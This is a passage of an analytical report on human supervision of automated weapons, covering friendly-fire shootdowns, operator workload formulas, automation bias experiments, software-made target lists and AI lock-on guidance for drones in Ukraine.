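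The fourth loss was an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The pilot was rescued. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that CENTCOM blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Abraham's *Iran war*, a Gulf News overview of such incidents, says the Pentagon has since decided to say "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire". The Pentagon has not published its full findings.

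The table compares the incidents and asks whether a rule requiring human approval for each shot would have made a difference.

| Incident | Who or what fired | What people contributed | Would required approval have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The crew, on the captain's decision | Reported a climbing aircraft as descending | No, people did approve |
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew, by the British account; mode unclear | Accepted the computer's classification | Probably not |
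| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot, in automatic mode | Made the launchers ready without meaning to fire | Perhaps, if someone had doubted the track |
| F/A-18F, 2024 | The crew, on the captain's decision | Took friendly jets for missiles | No, the captain did approve |
| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Reportedly a Kuwaiti fighter pilot | Unconfirmed | Probably not, if the reports are right |
| F-16, 2026 | Another US aircraft | Unpublished | Unknown |

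Only the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown clearly involved a weapon firing when nobody intended it to. In at least two of the other cases, the rule already applied in practice, and a person approved the wrong target.

### Crew error, bad tasks or bad procurement

Military inquiries tend to start with the crew and usually find some fault there. The *Vincennes* operators reported the wrong altitude trend, the Patriot tactical director misunderstood the mode, and the captain of the *Gettysburg* made a decision that the Navy considers unreasonable. But crew error is a weak explanation for the Patriot failures. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed their training and their rules, and other crews made similar mistakes in the 2006 trial. Replacing the crew would not have helped much if the new crew had taken the same training course.

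Hawley's explanation, that automation left people with a task they do badly, accounts for this repetition. It also explains why the crew that shot down the Tornado did not question the computer, and why an officer could lose track of what a launcher would do once it was ready. It is less helpful for the *Vincennes*, whose crew were actively working on the problem rather than passively watching a screen. Bode and Watts stretch the explanation to cover both kinds of case by arguing that air defences leave operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". This describes the Patriot director's position well, but "minimal" does not fit the role of the *Vincennes*'s captain well, because he had the final say and four minutes to decide.

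Ding looks for the cause earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. Under the traditional waterfall model, contractors worked in a fixed sequence from requirements to design, coding and testing. Operators first tried the product near the end, when fundamental changes had become too expensive. Jaffe recalled that on Aegis, the company sent the Navy a requirements document and then got one meeting of a few hours to discuss it. Patriot had trouble telling friend from foe in exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix.

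An earlier Patriot failure supports Ding best. In 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Watching the console more closely would not have helped, since the crew had no reason to suspect that the clock was wrong.

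Ding tests this theory against two older ones. The first, "normal accidents", is that complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. The second, "high reliability", is that organisations can prevent most accidents through experience, training and learning from mistakes. Ding concedes that the false track behind the F/A-18 shootdown fits the first theory well, because it came from an unexpected interaction between radars. But Ding argues against the second that even operators with more experience probably could not have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information.

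The British inquiry gives some reason to doubt that last claim. If the crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute, and a short delay would have corrected the classification, then a crew practiced at spotting false alarms might have saved the aircraft. Holding fire would still have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit their radar. Ding's argument is much stronger if the crew had only ten seconds.

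The waterfall model can explain why known faults survived, but it cannot by itself explain why these systems had accidents and others did not. Most American military software of the period came from the same kind of procurement, including software in systems that never shot down a friendly aircraft. Ding's one example of the alternative is a tool the Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. It worked well with frequent feedback from users, but it did not have to identify targets.

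The most convincing account of the Patriot shootdowns combines these explanations. It starts with procurement, which left a known misclassification problem unfixed. Operators then had to catch the automation's errors, and their short, repetitive training made them unlikely to do so. The crews' own mistakes came last and mattered least, except for the order about the launchers. However, this account relies heavily on one expert, Hawley, who took part in the Army's study and wrote most of the public reports on it. Hawley is also one of Ding's main sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

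### What a handful of accidents cannot show

There were too few Patriot engagements to establish how often automatic modes go wrong. Two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements is 18 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. The count is also open to dispute. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, by including one in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the jet.

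The 18 per cent is the share of Patriot's shots that hit friendly aircraft, not the chance that Patriot would shoot at a friendly aircraft flying past. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the invasion, so that chance was very small. Pilots still had reason to worry, since the danger came from the side that was supposed to be protecting the airspace.

The accidents also cannot show whether crews would have done better without automation. That would require comparing them with similar crews who faced similar attacks in a manual mode, including the missiles those crews failed to stop. People make the same kind of mistake without an automatic launcher. In 1994, as Abraham recalls, American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq after a chain of failures in command, communication and identification.

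The known cases are not a representative sample either. A mistaken shot that kills allies or airline passengers leads to an inquiry, while one that misses may leave only a line in a classified log. Hawley mentions several reported close calls in 1991. Successful vetoes are even harder to find, because when an operator stops the system from firing at an airliner, there is no wreckage to investigate. Researchers who study accidents therefore see almost only the cases in which human supervision failed.

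The 2006 trial avoids part of this problem because testers could watch both the engagements that went well and those that did not. But Hawley gives no counts from the trial and thinks its crews were so poorly prepared that their results may not be a valid test of the new software.

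## How much one person can supervise

Since the early 2000s, researchers have used experiments to find out how many machines, or how many decisions, one person can handle. Accident inquiries mostly yield examples of failed supervision, but experiments also record the decisions people got right. The results matter to the distinction between partial and full autonomy because approval can become a formality when a person has too much work, even in consent mode.

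### The fan-out formula

Engineers call the number of machines that one operator can effectively control the "fan-out". Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore that performance. If a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to six others in the meantime, for a total of seven. If each drone needs 40 seconds of attention, the operator can manage only four.

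*FleetScape* (2026), a study of software for supervising inspection drones, measured how long pilots took to intervene. They took about 51 seconds to replan routes, 38 seconds to take over a drone in difficulty and 5 seconds to send off a recharged one. Each drone needed one of these interventions about every 263 seconds, and half of the interventions were only take-offs. Dividing 263 seconds by the average intervention time gives roughly 9 to 12 drones per pilot.

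The formula assumes that the operator can work without a break. In the first example, the operator spends 20 seconds on each of seven drones in a 140-second round, and so is busy the whole time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Five drones would keep the operator busy for 71 per cent of each round, so the practical limit is closer to five than to seven.

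Drones also have to wait for help, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of 20 seconds cuts the number of drones in the first example from seven to four, the same effect as doubling the interaction time. Even this version gives only an upper limit, and it applies to similar machines that work independently. An operator who can give one order to ten drones at once spends much less time on each. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on swarm software, proposes using such group orders to get beyond the 8 to 12 robots of earlier experiments.

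### An approval budget

Similar arithmetic applies to decisions. If targeting software proposes 200 targets in 30 minutes and one officer has to approve or reject each one, the officer has nine seconds per target, or about six to stay within the 70 per cent limit. In that time the officer has to look at the picture, judge whether the software has identified the object correctly, and check who else is nearby.

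| Officers sharing the list | Seconds per target | Seconds per target at 70 per cent busy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | 13 |
| 5 | 45 | 32 |
| 10 | 90 | 63 |

If a proper check takes a minute, the unit needs ten officers. A single officer working without pausing could properly check only 30 of the 200 targets. In consent mode the other 170 would have to wait, and some would probably move away. In veto mode the weapons would attack them unchecked.

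The officer could also stay in consent mode and check less carefully. Nobody has to order this, and it clears the queue while still leaving a log of 200 decisions. If the software is right nine times out of ten, an officer who approves everything will be right 180 times and may never hear about the 20 errors. Each approval without a visible problem makes it seem more reasonable to approve the next one quickly.

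The officer could average nine seconds per target by spending three seconds on each of 180 clear cases and 63 seconds on each of 20 doubtful ones. This is sensible if the doubtful cases look doubtful, but it fails when the software makes a convincing mistake, as Patriot's did with the Tornado.

### Consent and veto in simulations

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, ran some of the best-known experiments on this problem. In one, 42 Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles, which flew themselves, and redirected them to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. The results also supported the 70 per cent limit.

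Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared nine studies, including the Tomahawk one, to see how one person could supervise as many as twelve missiles. Operators who approved the computer's proposals and had some help with navigation could handle four or five vehicles. The next big increase, to between 8 and 12, came only in studies where the computer could act without prior approval, either in navigation or in running the mission.

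The comparison gives only limited support for letting weapons choose their own targets. Cummings and her colleagues class the Tomahawk study as consent mode for the mission itself, and only the flying ran without approval. An army may therefore be able to give each operator more weapons and still require the operator's consent to targets, as long as new targets do not appear too quickly. The researchers assigned these levels of automation afterwards, to studies that other teams had often designed for different purposes, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

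Cummings and Mitchell compared different kinds of computer help in a single experiment. Twelve people, nine of them officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The participants were in four groups:

- One group had a table of times and targets.
- Another had the same information as a coloured timeline.
- A third also got the computer's advice on how to avoid having too much to do at once.
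- The last had a veto mode, with 30 seconds to object before the computer armed or fired a weapon.

Including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 per cent for the veto group and by up to 67 per cent for the others. Most of the waiting came from problems that operators had not noticed, such as a drone left circling because they forgot to fire, or one flying into a danger zone. These problems caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one, so a heavier workload also made people worse at noticing what needed their attention.

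Capacity fell least in veto mode, but *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reports evidence of automation bias in the group that used it. Members of the group that received advice became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Each group had only three people, so the experiment is better evidence that these problems can occur than of how often they do.

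Consent mode does not prevent automation bias. Cummings, Bruni and their colleagues describe a study in which operators could accept or reject attack plans from simulated combat drones. The operators slipped into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals" and destroyed more non-targets at higher levels of automation. Reliable software can make this worse, because an operator who has seen a hundred correct proposals has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

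In a study with fewer machines, where people supervised up to four drones, consent mode led to better performance and a better grasp of the situation than veto mode, although a follow-up found no difference. Giving up consent therefore seems to gain little until the operator has more to supervise than one person can follow.

### One commander for a hundred robots

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried much larger numbers in its OFFSET programme, which began in 2017. The agency envisaged small infantry units using large teams of air and ground robots in cities (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021). At the final trial in November 2021, Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of one team's two swarm commanders, who mostly took turns (*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023).

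The team had up to 139 aerial and 44 ground robots, plus simulated ones. The commander on duty worked in a separate building, wore a virtual reality headset and gave orders such as "search this building". Software then chose the robots and planned their routes. In an account by Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

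Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm used them to estimate workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 estimates, 3.2 per cent counted as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while a commander was trying to get orders through a faulty network.

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of robots. Their evidence is good for moving the swarm around a town, but it hardly tests whether one person can approve targets. The robots searched for printed tags that stood for enemies, civilians and bombs, and the software looked up each tag in a table, so nobody had to decide whether a man was holding a rifle or a broom.

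The workload figures are also less certain than their precision suggests. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The researchers expected visual workload to be a main part of the job, but the headset had no eye tracker to measure it. They used an average from a model of a different task instead. The count of one person also leaves out the colleagues who changed batteries, watched for accidents and told the commander which buildings to search.

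One of the commanders described a situation much closer to approving targets. The commander felt "red lined" when the software could no longer be trusted to assign robots and someone had to pick them one at a time. Once, the commander had to launch only simulated drones from an area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander could control a hundred robots with a few orders, but had much more trouble when each robot needed a separate decision and a mistake could hurt someone.

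### Automation bias among officer cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, that found less automation bias than one might expect from the older simulations. Horowitz also worked on the Pentagon's directive.

The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then heard the opinion of an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. That opinion was wrong about half the time. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same test in 2022.

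On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. In a separate analysis of trials in which the AI was wrong, which adjusted for age, practice scores and other differences, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the AI was thoroughly tested as when told that it was still in testing, but the description made almost no difference to civilians.

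Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The researchers counted advice as followed only if a person changed an answer to match it, so someone whose first answer was right and matched the AI's may have been counted as rejecting the advice. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easy pictures, and four of the nine test conditions involved an AI, so about 520 trials should have included AI advice. The published percentages are based on 516 trials, so they seem to include nearly all of these, even those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer.

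The low rate of automation bias is more convincing, but the test made the bias fairly easy to avoid. The AI was wrong half the time, so the cadets had little reason to rely on it, and Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more of these errors with software that is consistently accurate. The cadets judged ten pictures, not 200. They also had to commit to an answer before they heard the AI's, while an operator in consent mode usually sees the computer's proposal first.

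The comparison with civilians is also limited because they may have had more reason to take advice. In practice rounds they were right only 52 per cent of the time, close to chance, while the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. The gap between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the experiment cannot show whether it comes from military training, familiarity with AI or the kind of person who goes to West Point.

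Kahn and colleagues think training is a plausible explanation, and the Patriot shootdowns also suggest that training matters. But CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which Kahn co-wrote, warns that interface design can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained airline pilots. The cadet experiment suggests that one remedy is to make operators record their own judgment before the software shows its answer, but this would take up time that an officer with nine seconds per target may not have.

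### Drone crews in Ukraine

Most armed drones in use are far from letting one person supervise two at once, let alone a hundred. When Cummings and her colleagues wrote in 2007, the American Predator and Shadow drones each needed a crew of two. In Ukraine, a team of three to six people commonly operates one attack drone at a time. One flies it, another may navigate or watch the picture from a reconnaissance drone, and others prepare the explosives, batteries and aerials or drive the vehicle.

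The pilot of a small attack drone steers by live video and can hardly look away, so neglect time is close to zero and the formula gives a fan-out of one drone per pilot. Software that took over the flying could raise the fan-out, but the crew would still need people to load and launch the drones.

Ukrainian units have started to give one pilot several drones. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal described attacks in which a reconnaissance drone and two bombers worked together using software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company. The operators gave the order to attack, and the drones coordinated when to strike. The operation took three people instead of nine, but that was still one person for every drone.

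In larger groups, several drones may need the pilot's attention at the same time, which an average fan-out doesn't show. Suppose one pilot has five drones and each needs full attention for the last 15 seconds of its attack. The pilot can watch every attack if the drones arrive one after another, over 75 seconds, but only one if they all arrive together. Spacing them out preserves the pilot's control but gives the defenders more time to shoot at each drone. A unit that wants to overwhelm the defenders therefore has a reason to let software handle the final approach.

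### Target lists made by software

Workload is harder to study at headquarters, where software proposes targets and officers review them out of public view. The most disputed case is Lavender, software that Israeli intelligence used during the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the military knew about one in ten of these identifications was wrong. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

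The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute how officers used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders would accept before a strike.

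These explanations are partly compatible. Commanders may have accepted weak evidence as policy, and officers may also have checked it hastily. A rule about confidence does not show how long anyone looked at a file. The 20-second figure comes from an anonymous officer, and the denial comes from the military, which is the accused party. Review logs could settle the question, but the military has not published any.

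Twenty analysts working 40 hours a week could spend ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names and finish in about eight weeks. That is about 6,200 hours of work, compared with about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. The length of the list therefore did not by itself make such short reviews necessary. If officers did spend only 20 seconds on each person, commanders either wanted the targets sooner or assigned too few people to check them.

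The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, CENTCOM reportedly relied on Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it had once taken. Maven helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short period.

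These figures measure how quickly information reached a commander and how few people it took to prepare it, but not how long anyone considered a target before approving it. A fast campaign can leave time for careful checks if software shortens the searching and sorting beforehand. But commanders can also use the time saved to attack more targets, in which case each target gets no more attention than before.

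The time available for each target also depends on whose review counts. In a hypothetical force that attacks 1,000 targets a day, 20 reviewers who share the list and work eight hours each have almost ten minutes per target. If one commander must approve all 1,000 in an eight-hour shift, each target gets about 29 seconds. The commander can reasonably rely on the reviewers' work, but then the reviewers do most of the judging, even if the log records the commander's approval.

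## Drones that finish an attack on a target a pilot chose

The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine usually has one target and a live picture of it, and so has an easier job than an officer with a thousand approvals to give. But jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link just before the drone arrives, and the picture disappears. Engineers on both sides have responded with software that steers the last part of the flight without the pilot. The pilot still chooses the target, but has to commit to it earlier.

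### Why the link fails near the target

A first-person-view (FPV) drone sends live video to its pilot's goggles, and the pilot steers by it until the drone hits the target and explodes. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers protect a valuable vehicle or position out to 200 or 300 metres, while larger ones disrupt much wider areas. At 25 metres per second, a drone takes 8 to 12 seconds to cross the smaller kind of zone, when the pilot would be making the final corrections. Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with its drones.

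A drone can also lose its link without any jamming. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex describes hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and says the strike would have been impossible without onboard guidance. By the horizon formula for ships, the curve of the Earth hides a drone at that distance from an aerial 4 metres high once the drone drops below about 8 metres, even over flat ground. Hills, trees and buildings block the signal sooner. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone, can lose its satellite signal in a steep dive, according to an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

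Guidance does not protect a drone from nets, shotguns or enemy interceptors. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer in Ukraine's Azov corps estimates that electronic warfare makes up only about 10 per cent of efforts to counter drones. His unit's drones fly far behind the front, so the share may well be higher for FPV crews attacking a trench or a tank with its own jammer.

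### One attack by radio, one with image lock-on

An ordinary FPV attack by radio goes roughly like this:

1. A reconnaissance drone spots a vehicle, and a crew launches an FPV drone towards it.
2. The pilot flies to the area by video, which often takes more than 20 minutes.
3. The pilot finds the vehicle, decides that it is the right one and dives.
4. The pilot keeps steering until the drone hits, and can turn away until the last second or two.

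If a jammer cuts the link during the dive, the drone usually crashes or misses. With image lock-on, the first two steps are the same, but the attack ends differently:

1. The pilot puts a cursor on the vehicle, checks an enlarged picture of it and flips a switch.
2. Software finds the vehicle again in each new camera image and steers towards it.
3. As long as the link works, the pilot can adjust the drone's path, and on some models can take back full control.
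4. The link fails, and the drone flies on and hits the vehicle.

In the radio attack, the last human decision comes just before impact. In the lock-on attack, it comes when the link fails, because the pilot could have stopped the drone until then. Jamming normally ends an attack without lock-on because the pilot loses control, but a locked-on drone continues the attack with nobody in control.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a strike on the occupied village of Borysivka that followed the second pattern. Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones sent against warehouses where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. For the third attempt, a different crew used a Bumblebee, a small drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google. The navigator compared the video with a digital map and agreed that they had found the building,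 and the pilot locked on. The Bumblebee lost its connection on the way down and hit an outside wall. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed any soldiers.

In a test by NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that sells a lock-on module called Underdog, the pilot locked an unarmed drone on to a moving car, took his hands off the controls and let the drone dive. Just before it reached the windscreen, he took over and steered it away, then did the same again. He could prevent the collisions only because his link to the drone still worked.

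### From 16 seconds to 80

The New York Times reports that early Underdog modules could guide a drone over the last 400 metres, and later ones over 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. If the link fails right after lock-on, the drone flies without a human check for a time equal to its distance from the target at lock-on divided by its speed. The table assumes a drone flying at 25 metres per second towards a fixed point, and also shows how far someone nearby could move before it arrives.

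| Lock distance | Time to impact | Person running at 3 m/s | Car driving at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 16 s | 48 m | 220 m |
| 1 km | 40 s | 120 m | 560 m |
| 2 km | 80 s | 240 m | 1.1 km |

If the target is a car driving away at 50 km/h, the drone gains about 11 metres on it each second, so a chase from 2 kilometres takes three minutes. A faster drone takes less time. Shumlianskyi (2026) reports in *American Hornet*, an article based largely on Russian examinations of wreckage, that the Hornet locks on at an average of 300 to 500 metres and can dive at 200 km/h. That would leave only five to nine seconds between lock-on and impact.

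These are upper limits, because the link may last for part of the dive. A pilot who locks on at 2 kilometres but loses the signal only at the edge of a 250-metre jamming zone is without control for just the last 10 seconds before the drone hits. A lock distance of 400 metres is enough to get past the portable jammers that CSIS describes. Locking on at 2 kilometres instead helps against stronger jammers and in hilly country, but it can add 64 seconds when nobody can call off the attack.

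A lot can change in 80 seconds. Soldiers beside a truck may put up their hands, and the laws of war forbid attacking people who have clearly surrendered. A Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS recalled seeing only drones on the battlefield until he gave himself up. Soldiers in his position may have only a drone to surrender to, and a drone that has lost its link can't show anyone their raised hands. A family may drive up behind the truck, or the driver may turn into a village street. In each case, a pilot who could still see the drone's video could break off the attack, and would be legally required to if it had clearly become unlawful.

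The tracker can also jump to another object, for example when the truck passes behind trees or overtakes a similar one. NORDA's test avoided this problem because it used only one car, with no traffic and nothing to block the camera's view. Shumlianskyi mentions cases of Hornets changing target and attacking infantry. He suspects that the soldiers were on a list of priority targets, but his account doesn't establish whether an operator or the software made the switch.

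Locking on from farther away gives such errors more time to happen and also makes them more likely. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard says that successful locking often depends on how many pixels the target fills. With the same camera, a truck at 2,000 metres fills a twenty-fifth of the pixels it would fill at 400 metres, so the software has the least visual detail about the target when it starts its longest unsupervised flights.

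### How far lock-on has spread

The first attempt to introduce lock-on widely went badly. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the guidance company Twist Robotics, dates the first large-scale use to March 2024. He says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that interest collapsed by June, after another company sold cheap kits without training and soldiers saw them fail. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features that year, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built.

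Adoption was much broader by the end of 2025. NORDA had delivered more than 50,000 modules, and another company, X-Drone, had supplied more than 30,000 weapons with AI software. But 50,000 modules would equip about 1 per cent of the 4.5 million FPV drones that Ukraine produced in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study. The real share was higher because other firms also sold guidance. Still, the New York Times found that drones under full human control were far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

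*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes a second wave in 2026, when AI guidance spread from short-range quadcopters to fixed-wing drones that hunt supply trucks up to about 150 miles (240 kilometres) behind the front. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian organisation that trains drone crews, had told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that AI targeting worked best at 40 to 120 kilometres, against fixed and valuable targets such as radars. Crews generally avoided it near the front line, where a mistake could kill their own side.

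President Zelensky said that strikes beyond 20 kilometres quadrupled between February and April 2026, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. The Hornet was one of the main drones in this campaign, but one of its operators warns in NV's *Hornet vs Zebra* against crediting the results to a single model, because tactics, intelligence and the crews' experience improved at the same time. The title refers to Russian trucks that soldiers painted with stripes to confuse the drones' software.

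The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that they say can strike by itself after an operator has chosen the target. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) finds that across the war, militaries use AI mostly for narrow jobs such as terminal guidance and tracking, while people still make the decision to kill.

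### What the hit rates measure

Most reports on guided drones describe a large improvement in hit rates. Nover cites one of the earliest figures, a forecast a Ukrainian official gave Reuters in 2024, in *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Later figures come from officers, officials and companies.

| Reported by | Without guidance | With guidance | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
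| Nover | 30–50% | About 80%, a forecast | An unnamed Ukrainian official |
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | People in several military organisations and companies |
| The New York Times, on the Bumblebee | Not given | Over 70% | The manufacturer's sales pamphlet |
| The New York Times, on the Merops interceptor | Not given | Up to 95% | Mykhailo Fedorov, a deputy prime minister |

None of these figures comes from a published trial, and the people who supplied them mostly use, buy or sell the drones. CSIS describes strikes as "three to four times more likely to succeed", but its own figures show a rise from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, which could be anywhere from three and a half to eight times. It also reports that typical FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and those flown by highly skilled pilots 30 to 50 per cent. Much of the claimed gain may therefore come from bringing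 average pilots up to the standard of good ones and somewhat beyond.

The hit rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 before their pilots find a target, and locks on with the other 60, of which 45 hit. The hit rate is 75 per cent per lock-on but 45 per cent per launch. The rate in a pamphlet that advertises direct hits "via autonomous terminal guidance" could well be per lock-on. The definition of a hit varies too. Operators told CSIS that guided drones land within a "reasonable" radius, which is probably close enough to hit a tank but not necessarily where its armour is thin.

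Some users are much less impressed. Technicians, including an officer who tests new technology for Ukraine's Khartia brigade, told the New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. In September 2025 a drone pilot in another brigade described AI targeting to Euromaidan Press as "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Khartia drone unit, found the software most useful when the target was already burning. He said that trees confused it and that it could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles.

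The manufacturers' claims are very different. CSIS describes one system that can reportedly hit targets moving at up to 80 km/h. Both accounts may be true, since a car on an open road in daylight is much easier to follow than one driving through a wood. The software also improved quickly. In April 2025, two Bumblebees flew autonomously against a moving armoured vehicle that carried a jammer and was covered in anti-drone protection. The vehicle stopped only after the second hit.

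Guidance can be worth buying even if it works much less well than advertised. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, says its module costs $50 to $100, and an official at the government's defence technology agency estimates about $150 per drone for a simple system. If an ordinary drone costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. A $650 drone with guidance would cost about $870 per hit at a 75 per cent hit rate, and would be cheaper per hit than the ordinary drone at any rate above 19.5 per cent. The kits of 2024 presumably fell short of even that lower rate, or soldiers thought they did.

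Lock-on also makes pilots easier to train. CSIS reports that people can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. This helps an army that is short of pilots, but it doesn't make them better at judging what they see. A beginner with a good tracker may hit targets as reliably as an expert and still be worse at telling an ambulance from an army van.

### Interceptors with one button

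Ukraine also uses guided drones to shoot down other drones, especially the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. An interceptor drone costs $1,000 to $5,000 by Molloy's estimate, while an air defence missile costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions.

Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* describes the LITAVR, an interceptor drone. The manufacturer has built terminal guidance into every new LITAVR since March 2026. The software highlights a target at up to 2 kilometres, depending on the weather. The operator confirms the target by eye and presses a button marked "Intercept", and the drone then flies to the target. The operator can still control the thrust and detonate the drone, so pressing the button need not be the last human decision.

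The LITAVR's top speed of 300 km/h is about 83 metres per second. If it flies at that speed towards an attack drone approaching at 50 metres per second, they close a 2-kilometre gap in 15 seconds. Closing the same gap from behind takes a minute, which gives the operator four times as long to notice a mistake, provided the link holds.

Ukraine's defence ministry says that its technology can automate up to 95 per cent of the interception cycle, leaving the operator only to pick the target. This percentage is a poor measure of how much of the decision is left to a person, because the remaining 5 per cent includes the choice of what to destroy. That choice is usually less troubling here than in an attack on the ground, because a Shahed has no crew who could be harmed or try to surrender. The main danger is to Ukraine's own drones and crewed aircraft, which share the same airspace. Safety therefore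 depends, as it did in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, on whether someone has identified the object correctly before launching an attack.

### Fibre-optic cable as the alternative

A fibre-optic drone lets a pilot attack despite jamming without handing the last part of the attack to software. The drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it that carries video and commands, so radio jammers can't interrupt them and hills can't block them. The pilot sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment, as in a radio-controlled attack without interference.

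Russia was using such drones by March 2024, and Ukraine soon followed. Some people who have worked on both technologies think fibre was the better solution. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that it had proved "far more effective than AI-based targeting", which often failed in unusual situations. Axe's 2026 account suggests that this judgment no longer holds for long-range strikes, though it may still hold for the front line.

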